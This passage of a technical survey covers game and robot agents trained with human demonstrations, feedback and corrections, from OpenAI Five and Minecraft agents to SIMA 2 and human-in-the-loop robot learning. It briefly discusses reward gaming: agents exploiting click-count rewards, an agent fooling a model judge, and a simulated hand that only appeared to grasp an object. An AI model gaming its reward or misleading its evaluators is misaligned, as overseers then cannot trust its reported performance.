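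They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, so that neither side could gain from behaviour that helped both equally. Because heroes become much more powerful as a match goes on, they reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play. Otherwise, the agent would have learned mostly from the end of the game.

The team also put some of their knowledge into the practice games. Early in training, the agents learned to avoid Roshan, a monster they were too weak to kill, and they might never have tried again once they were strong enough. The researchers therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that it was sometimes easy to beat.

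In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that total includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items. Scripts chose what to buy and which abilities to improve. OpenAI used human game data only to vary the purchases during training.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they rewarded an agent only for the final result. It learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently but needed far more practice than an agent trained on the full reward. The extra rewards were therefore helpful but not essential for reaching that fairly low standard. Even with them, the full system trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used up to 1,536 graphics processors just to update its network.

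### Three ways to reach a diamond

Minecraft has no opponent to provide an evenly matched game. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps.

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to work out the action from the video. This is easier than choosing an action, because the network can use video of what happened next. If the inventory opens, for example, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.

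The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the result. The policy could chop trees but was far below human level, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the people they had hired. Training it further to imitate videos about the start of the game improved these skills. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning over 14 billion steps of play, rewarding the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

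The finished agent obtained diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal obtained diamonds in 15% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent was about as good as people at finding diamonds, but worse at finishing the task by making the pickaxe.

Both the imitation and the penalty were necessary. An agent trained from scratch earned almost no reward. One that started from imitation but had no penalty stalled after 100,000 games and never got beyond wood, sticks and crafting tables. An agent with the penalty but without the extra videos about the early game learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron, probably because it almost never smelted iron by chance.

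The labelled play was a small part of the cost. Tests with smaller labelled sets suggested that 100 hours of play might have been enough, and Baker and colleagues estimated that the labelled data they needed cost about $2,000. Training the large imitation policy took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without any recordings of human play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The world model learns from the agent's play in the real game, and the policy practises on short sequences that the world model generates, so the agent learns more from each real step.

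All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which took about nine days on one graphics processor. But even at the end of training, they found a diamond in only 0.4% of games.

The task was also easier to explore. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command, whereas Baker and colleagues' agent had to move a mouse through menus and drag items into place. Its designers also changed how blocks break so that the agent did not have to hold down a button for long, a requirement that would keep a random agent from getting its first log. DreamerV3 used no human recordings, but people had still marked out the route by giving it a point for each of 12 items leading to the diamond.

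Dreamer 4, by contrast, learned only from recordings, without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of the play that Baker and colleagues had paid for. They then trained a policy to imitate the useful parts and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. Learning from recordings could be useful for robots, which can cause damage while they practise.

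Dreamer 4 played with a mouse and keyboard and obtained a diamond in about seven of 1,000 hour-long games (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before the diamond, in 29% of games. The best imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, made one in 11%. People again chose the steps towards the diamond, giving Dreamer 4 a fixed list of tasks to complete in order.

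| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 1,962 hours with recorded actions and about 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Steps in the game during reinforcement learning | 14 billion | 100 million | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
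| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

We can't use these success rates to rank the three methods, because the controls and time limits differ. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap compared Dreamer 4 with an earlier version of Baker and colleagues' agent that had learned only by imitation and rarely got further than making sticks. They say that Dreamer 4 did better with 100 times less data, but this counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected. If we count only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less.

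### Does human knowledge limit the final result?

Some researchers object that human knowledge helps a system at first but holds it back later. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a well-known statement of this view. Sutton returned to the subject with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from Sutton's research institute, Amii, summarises their theme as a move beyond learning only from human data, towards systems that learn from their own interactions. Silver and colleagues had already warned in the AlphaGo Zero paper that human data may "impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it.

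The objection is strongest against pure imitation. AlphaGo Zero soon beat the network trained to predict human moves, and AlphaStar's imitation policy was much weaker than the final agent.

The case against using human play as a starting point is weaker, because neither AlphaStar nor AlphaGo Master was limited to the level of the people it had copied. AlphaStar started by imitating human players and rose from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo that also started from human games, beat leading professionals 60–0.

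Starting from human games could still lead to a lower final level than starting from nothing. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master, which started from them, by 89 games to 11. The two had the same network design and learning algorithm, but Master also used hand-written features and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show whether its human start made it weaker.

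A permanent penalty is more likely to limit an agent. For a single choice, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

where π₀(a) is how often the imitation policy picks the action and r(a) is its reward. Suppose the imitation policy picks a brilliant move once in 10,000 times, and the move is worth one point more than the usual one. With β at 0.2, the trained agent will play it only about 1.5% of the time. With β at 0.05, it will play it more than 99.9% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore keep an agent from using a better move even after it has found it, and weakening the penalty removes most of the limit. But an action that the imitation policy never takes stays ruled out at any strength.

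AlphaStar shows that human habits can last through training. It could select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can, but it didn't seem to use this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned from people. In this case, the habit was welcome because it made the matches fairer.

OpenAI Five had a different kind of permanent limit because scripts bought its items. Berner and colleagues believed the agent could have played better without the scripts, but kept them because it was already beating the best human players. Removing them would have taken more engineering. It would also have been risky, because when the team gave the agent control of a new action, it sometimes learned never to use that action and then failed to learn skills that depended on it.

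Knox and Stone reduced the influence of live human scoring as the agent learned, which suggests a way to keep the early help without limiting the agent later. Vinyals and colleagues kept their penalty throughout training, so it is unclear whether AlphaStar would have become stronger if they had gradually removed it.

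## Tasks in game worlds that no program can score

A program can check whether a Minecraft player has found a diamond, but not whether a player has built a house that suits its village. Building such a house was one of four tasks in MineRL BASALT, a competition that researchers ran in 2021 and 2022 to promote methods for training agents from human input. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

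| Task | What the description asked for | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Pen at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| House | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village | 12 minutes |

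### Why a checker fails

If a designer rewarded the agent for using the same materials as the neighbouring houses, a heap of the right blocks would get full marks. If the reward also measured similarity in shape, an exact copy of the house next door would score best, but the organisers preferred slight variations. A penalty for changing the landscape would stop the agent from levelling the ground, which the rules allowed and the site might require.

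Simple statistics have the same weakness. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found in *BEDD* that people building a house clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times. The count can reveal a failure, since an agent that never clicks has built nothing. But an agent rewarded for clicking could scatter 180 blocks across a field, and the researchers warn against training on such measures.

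People can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one at once. Judges who compared videos of the 2022 entries with videos of two expert players ranked both players far above every program on all four tasks. Similar attempts were harder to rank, and judges called 44% of the comparisons on the house task a draw.

The organisers also wanted a harder test of learning from people than earlier work had used. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that many Atari games end or get stuck when the player does the wrong thing, so an agent can infer the goal from the game, and even agents driven only by curiosity can score well. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright was most of what it needed to learn. In Minecraft,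 an agent can't infer in this way which of the many possible activities the designer has in mind.

### Scripts and imitation beat learned rewards

To rank the entries, the organisers showed people two videos of different agents attempting the same task in the same world and asked which agent had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses.

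*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, trained one network to imitate how people moved around, and another to recognise 12 kinds of scene from about 82,000 images that people had labelled. Hand-written rules connected the two. For example, when the second network classified the scene as the inside of a cave with high confidence, a script ended the episode. The runner-up, obsidian, used only imitation.

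The third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from comparisons and demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari. The team ran out of time to collect human choices, so it used a program that ranked any clip of a person above any clip of the agent, any clip of the agent above one of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a policy trained only by imitation.

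The labels probably caused the failure. A network can tell a person from an agent by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about waterfalls, so a reward model can predict its labels well and still be useless as a reward.

In 2022 the organisers gave entrants a new set of recordings and the Video PreTraining model, which could already explore and chop trees. Milani and colleagues later counted 361 hours of recordings, but the competition's own report, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), puts the total at more than 600. The report gives the following scores, where 0 is roughly the average of everyone rated.

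| Entrant | Approach | House | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Scripts, image recognition and imitation | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Imitation with hand-written triggers | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.42 | −0.32 |
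| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward learned from comparisons | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, aiming for a reward learned from comparisons | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's team noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then does a job there. Their agent learned to walk around by imitation. It found caves, animals and flat ground with networks trained on images the team had labelled, and it built the house from scripts for pillars, walls and doors. Most of the human help was therefore expertise written into code, which would have to be rewritten for a different task.

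This approach worked best on the parts of a task that are easy to define. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but judges rated its choice of location and its photographs well below the players'.

### What BASALT showed about RLHF

Learning a reward from human judgement should help most on tasks like these, since nobody can write the reward by hand. Yet none of the leading teams in 2021 used live human feedback, and the two 2022 teams that tried learning a reward from comparisons scored slightly lower on average than plain imitation. Both of those teams won research prizes for their ideas.

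The competition rules explain part of this. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents on one graphics processor, using at most four days of training and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks combined. The judges of the final videos took about five minutes per comparison. At that pace, ten hours would produce about 120 comparisons, or 30 per task. Christiano and colleagues had used many times more comparisons, even for simple robots.

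The final judging alone took 273 hours and cost $14,849 for 3,049 usable comparisons. Judges watched whole attempts, answered several extra questions and explained their choices in writing, so comparisons for training could have been quicker. But a two-second clip, which was enough to judge a backflip, shows little about whether a house fits its village. Longer tasks take more time to judge and are also harder for the agent to learn.

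Teams also had to get reinforcement learning to work with a large pretrained network, and KABasalt spent much of its effort dealing with incompatible software. The results are therefore good evidence that RLHF was impractical for a small team with a few months and a small budget, but weak evidence about what it could do with more time and money.

### Marking progress in a simulated house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used far more human judgements to train an agent to follow requests and answer questions in a virtual house full of furniture and toys. A person might ask it to put a tissue roll on the bathtub or build a tower. The agent first learned by imitating recordings in which one person made requests and another carried them out.

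People scrolled through a recording of one five-minute session and marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, entering the bedroom or picking up the duck counted as progress, while wandering into another room or picking up something else counted as a mistake. The team decided against asking people to compare sessions because two sessions might involve different rooms, objects and requests, so people couldn't sensibly say which was better.

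The judges made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. The marks resemble live scoring, but the judges could pause and rewind, so the software didn't have to estimate which action a late button press referred to.

The reward model looks at everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment and produces a number U, which estimates how well the session is going. A mark of progress between two moments means that the person prefers the later one. The model can therefore learn from the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, with two moments from one session in place of two clips. For an earlier moment with value U₁ and a later one with value U₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

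- If all the marks show progress, the loss is −log σ(U₂ − U₁).
- If all the marks show mistakes, the loss is −log σ(U₁ − U₂).
- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (U₂ − U₁)², which keeps U steady when nothing important happens.

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), and the constant C sets how much the unmarked stretches count. The software skips any pair of moments that has both kinds of mark between them.

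The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so its rewards over a session add up to the total rise in U. If picking up the duck earns a point, dropping it again should lose one. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping rule discourages loops in a similar way, but here the model learns U from people's marks, and the change in U is the whole reward. Using a simpler model's predictions of the marks themselves as the reward produced a significantly worse agent.

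The team also needed examples of clearly wrong behaviour. For about a third of the sessions, the software made one by swapping in a request or an answer from a different session, so that what the agent did or said no longer made sense.

For reinforcement learning, the software recreated the start of a recorded session and replayed the person's requests while the agent acted freely. This let the agent practise without a person present, but no one could answer if it asked a question. The agent also kept training on the human recordings throughout.

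### Results against imitation and human players

In the final test, people gave the agent requests for five minutes and judged whether it had carried them out. The agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the success rate of people doing the same job. It was faster and significantly more successful than the agent trained by imitation alone.

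In a simple automatic test, the agent had to put one named object next to another. The imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning with the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate, while further imitation made little difference. An imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters also did worse than the one trained with the learned reward.

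The Interactive Agents Team also trained an agent with hand-written rewards, using programs that checked six skills, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. The agent did well on those six tests but badly when people judged it on 162 scenarios taken from real sessions, presumably because people phrase requests in many more ways than the programs covered.

More rounds of feedback also helped. The team collected 55,000 sessions of people asking for towers and trained an agent on the marks. They then collected another 66,000 sessions with the improved agent and trained again. After the second round, judges scored the agent higher than human players at building towers.

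These results support RLHF for tasks that no program can score, but they took a great deal of human work. At five minutes each, the marked sessions add up to about 30,000 hours of recordings. The improvement was smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects. Because people mark what looks like progress at the time, an agent may learn to avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when a longer task requires it.

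### SIMA 2 and a model as the judge

By 2025, a general AI model could do some of this judging. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the company's Gemini model to play commercial 3D games from the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. The trained model could follow requests such as going to the house "colored like a ripe tomato".

SIMA 2 still learned the controls from recordings of people playing, which made up most of its training data. Without this training, a small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of the team's automatically scored tasks, and a larger one on 7.0%. Those models already knew a lot about games but could not reliably turn that knowledge into key presses and mouse movements. In some recording sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it led to.

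The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. People also helped by exploring the games from random starting points and suggesting tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced players in the games it had trained on. The comparison with players slightly favors the agent, because they had to meet the same time limits, some as short as three seconds.

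In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, Gemini models replaced the people who set tasks and judge attempts. One model suggested tasks. Another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as learning new games without additional human data.

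The SIMA Team still used human judgement to shape the rubric, adjusting its wording until the model's scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts. The team describes this set of attempts as small and doesn't report how often the model and the people agreed.

SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours of experience in the game. But the same model supplied both the training reward and these scores. If that model consistently mistook some failure for success, the agent could have learned to produce that failure while its scores still rose. People made this kind of error when OpenAI's simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

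A separate test gives better evidence that the agent improved. After training on tasks that Gemini had chosen, SIMA 2 got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings when a person told it what to do next, and it built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a player can make the next item, so a lenient judge could not have produced this result. But the result doesn't show that the judge can assess qualities such as style, which were the hard part of BASALT.

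In November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still featured SIMA 2 and listed no successor. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes the company's more recent work on games, including partnerships with developers to create new kinds of play.

General-purpose models have become much better at long tasks in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They controlled their players by writing code for an existing software library, so they did not need to learn to use a mouse and keyboard from human recordings. A program could also check whether they had reached their goal. The run doesn't show whether they could build a house that people would prefer to a human player's, but it suggests that gathering materials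 and putting up walls would no longer be the main difficulty.

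## Robots corrected by a person during training

A game agent can fail thousands of times with little consequence, but a robot arm learning to press a memory card into a computer has only one body, moves in real time and can break the card. One solution is for a person to stand by with a controller and take over when the robot goes wrong. Taking over can rescue an attempt that was about to fail, and it also records an example of what to do in a situation the robot couldn't handle.

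### Why copying is not enough

Robots usually start by copying demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes further training on demonstrations as the default way to adapt a general robot model to a new robot or task.

Demonstrations show only the situations a competent person gets into. Suppose the table-clearing robot learns from recordings in which every plate arrives directly above the rack. It copies the movement slightly wrong, so a plate arrives a centimetre too far to the left. No recording shows what to do from there, so the robot partly guesses its next movement and may push the plate further off course. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

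Failing to recover from mistakes hurts a robot most on long tasks. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step and never returns to it. On average, it spends about half a step off the path in a ten-step task and about two steps in a 20-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the time off the path, because a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps left after it. If the robot always recovered after one step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

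In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot first learns from demonstrations and then acts on its own. An expert says what they would have done in the situations the robot reached, and the robot retrains on the old and new examples. After several rounds, the examples include situations that the robot's mistakes lead to.

People find it hard to specify the right movement for an arm they aren't controlling. A later version, *human-gated* DAgger (HG-DAgger), therefore lets the person watch and take the controls when the robot is doing badly. The robot learns to copy what the person did, but because it is still only imitating, it can't discover a better or faster method than the one it was shown.

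### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used takeovers for reinforcement learning instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns one task at a time on a real robot:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart from camera images, and this classifier then gives the robot a reward when the task is complete.
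2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.
4. The software saves the robot's own steps in a second store, and the operator's corrections in both.
5. The learning algorithm repeatedly draws equal numbers of steps from the two stores and updates the policy.

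Sampling equally from both stores keeps the human examples from being outnumbered during training. If the demonstration store holds 2,500 steps and the other store holds 25,000, the algorithm replays each step in the demonstration store ten times as often as each step in the other.

Apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements, the reward is sparse. Luo and colleagues avoided reward shaping because it takes time to design and has to be redone for each task. The algorithm instead works backwards from success. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of action a in state s, by minimising

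loss = (Q(s, a) − [r + γQ(s′, a′)])²

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that followed, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. Each success therefore raises the value of the steps that led to it. The demonstrations and rescued attempts provide successes even when the robot has never succeeded alone. It doesn't matter whether the person or the robot chose an action, because the formula uses only what happened next.

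This also encourages speed. With γ at 0.98, a reward of 1 is worth 0.13 if it is 100 steps away and 0.36 if it is 50 steps away.

### Twelve tasks and what the corrections added

HIL-SERL trained 12 policies, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. The table compares them with policies trained by imitation.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success of imitation | Time per attempt, imitation (s) | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL (s) |
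|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fit the second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Fit the top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
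| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a belt over two pulleys | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

HIL-SERL achieved near-perfect success after one to 2.5 hours of training, although the belt task took six hours. Its success rate was roughly double the 49.7% average for imitation learning. It also cut the average time per attempt from 9.6 seconds to 5.4.

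On the first ten tasks, the imitation policies learned through HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice episodes as reinforcement learning and about as many interventions. Jenga and pan flipping don't suit live correction, so the imitation policies for those tasks learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. Without those two tasks, imitation averaged 54%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

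As HIL-SERL learned, the share of steps under human control fell to zero, with operators making long takeovers at first and brief ones later. With HG-DAgger, an imitation learning method, operators had to keep intervening, and the share did not fall consistently. Its policies did worse than HIL-SERL's even though they received at least as much help.

To test the effect of corrections, Luo and colleagues removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% on pan flipping, but operators could hardly correct the robot during that task anyway. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every time on all three tasks. For the two assembly tasks, a person's corrections in the right situations helped more than many extra demonstrations.

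The trained robots could also recover from some mishaps. When a person forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot picked the part up again and carried on. Luo and colleagues attribute this to exploration during training, through which a robot can learn what to do after a bad grasp.

### RECAP and the separate value of practice

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used human corrections to train a much larger general model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes this *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The company trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it on particular tasks with a method called RECAP.

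The robot attempts a task many times, with an expert taking over in some of the attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, a success ends the cost, and a failure brings a large penalty. A second network learns to predict the remaining return, V, so for an attempt that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. (The company rescales these numbers for each task.)

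RECAP then calculates whether each action was better than expected:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 320 remain. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30. If the later prediction were 380, the advantage would be −30. MacGlashan and colleagues treated live praise and criticism as an estimate of the same kind of quantity, but RECAP calculates it from the results of whole attempts.

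In the last stage, the policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with an extra input that labels each one "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is deployed, the input is set to positive to prompt the better kind of action. For most tasks, about 40% of the practice data is labeled positive. Corrections are always labeled positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

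RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after training on demonstrations for the task, so the gains come from the new robot data. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

That data included both corrections and autonomous practice, and Amin and colleagues did not run the same task with and without corrections. The closest they came was to use different mixtures on different tasks:

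- **T-shirts and shorts:** Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no corrections, raised successful folds per hour by about 50%.
- **Cardboard boxes:** Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 corrected ones, doubled successful boxes per hour. The rate fell after the first round before it rose.

The T-shirt result shows that practice alone can produce a large gain when the robot is already fairly good. The larger gain on boxes can't be credited to the corrections, because the task was different and the robot had more data. In a third experiment, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, which it did 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, so this experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of corrections either.

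Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried, while practice improves details such as speed. With T-shirts, the robot became nearly as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct usefully.

### Giving credit to the mistake before a rescue

In HIL-SERL, when a person corrects the robot's mistake and the task then succeeds, the robot can learn to value the mistake. Suppose the robot moves a part the wrong way, a person brings it back, and the task succeeds 60 steps after the mistake. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.98, working backwards from the success gives the wrong move a value of about 0.3, so the robot may learn to repeat it. Luo and colleagues noticed a related problem and advised operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates.

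*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method intended to correct credit assignment. PACT trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If the estimate drops shortly before a person takes over, the software marks that stretch as a probable mistake.

PACT then compares the person's action at the moment of the takeover with the one the robot would have taken. The person's action should have the higher value. If the robot's estimates rank its own action higher, PACT subtracts the difference from the values it is learning for the marked stretch. It subtracts the full difference at the last step and only 5% of it at the earliest, since early steps are less likely to have caused the problem. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's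 action and away from its own.

| Five-task results | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Success on assembly, the hardest task | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Average share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Average training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

The assembly task was to lift a part off one peg and place it on the next. In a separate block-insertion test, removing the credit correction lowered the success rate after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%.

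The correction is imprecise. Compared with the rewards that followed, HIL-SERL's values for the marked stretches were slightly too high and PACT's were too low, and PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. But those rewards came after a person had rescued the robot, so they were higher than the robot would have earned after its mistakes without help. PACT's low values may therefore be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

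### Starting from a policy that half works

Another way to save time is to keep what the robot has learned by copying and train only the adjustments. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained an imitation policy on 20 demonstrations and froze it. A second network learned a correction to add to each movement:

movement = imitation policy's movement + learned correction

The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with the skill it has copied. When a person takes over, the network learns to output the person's movement minus the one the imitation policy would have made. The three steps before a takeover also receive a small penalty, but only for the first two takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

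| Task | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole, easy | 36% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in a hole, hard | 28% | 30% | 64% | 96% |
| Lid in an opening | 44% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

Ten minutes was enough for two of the tasks. The final results took 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 for the others. HIL-SERL eventually did nearly as well on the two peg tasks but never learned to route the cable, which has to go round a post before reaching its socket.

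How the software uses a correction can matter as much as whether a person gives one. A version of this design that stored human takeovers but left out the three features above never exceeded 24% success on any task. On the easy peg, removing only the direct copying of corrections cut success from 100% to 20%.

Correcting the robot during training gave better results than recording more demonstrations, but on some tasks it also took more of the person's time. For the cable task, recording 100 demonstrations took about an hour and produced a policy that succeeded 80% of the time with two cameras. Twenty demonstrations and 45 minutes of supervised practice would take about 57 minutes, and the resulting policy succeeded 88% of the time. On the hard peg, Res-HIL took roughly 51 minutes and reached 96%, compared with 30 minutes and 60% for demonstrations alone.

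Staying close to the imitation policy makes the robot slower. On the three insertion tasks, successful attempts took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds with HIL-SERL and 2.7 to 6.0 seconds with Res-HIL.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, tried to benefit from human examples early in training without limiting the robot later. Their method first estimates how valuable the human way of doing the task is. Training then raises the robot's own estimate if it is lower, but leaves it alone if it is higher. The robot explores mainly among movements similar to those people made, but the method doesn't penalize it for doing something different within that range.

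ReF-HIL reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. On a cable task, its success rate after about 70 minutes was 90%, but 45% when the researchers restored a penalty for departing from the human-based policy. Each figure comes from one training run, but the comparison supports the earlier concern about permanent penalties like AlphaStar's.

### Different teams, very different results

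The newer papers also tested HIL-SERL as a baseline, and its results varied enormously.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, who created it | 12 assembly and handling tasks | 100% on all |
| Liu et al., for AutoSERL | Six insertion, hanging and drawer tasks | 100% on all |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues, for Res-HIL | Three insertion and two cable tasks | 84–100% on insertion, 0% on cables |
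| Liu and colleagues, for PACT | Five pressing, picking and insertion tasks | 10–85% |
| Luo and colleagues, for ReF-HIL | Five pushing, assembly and cable tasks | 0–17% |

In the ReF-HIL tests, the imitation method HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, reversing the original ranking. HG-DAgger succeeded 87% of the time at pushing a block into place, compared with 17% for HIL-SERL.

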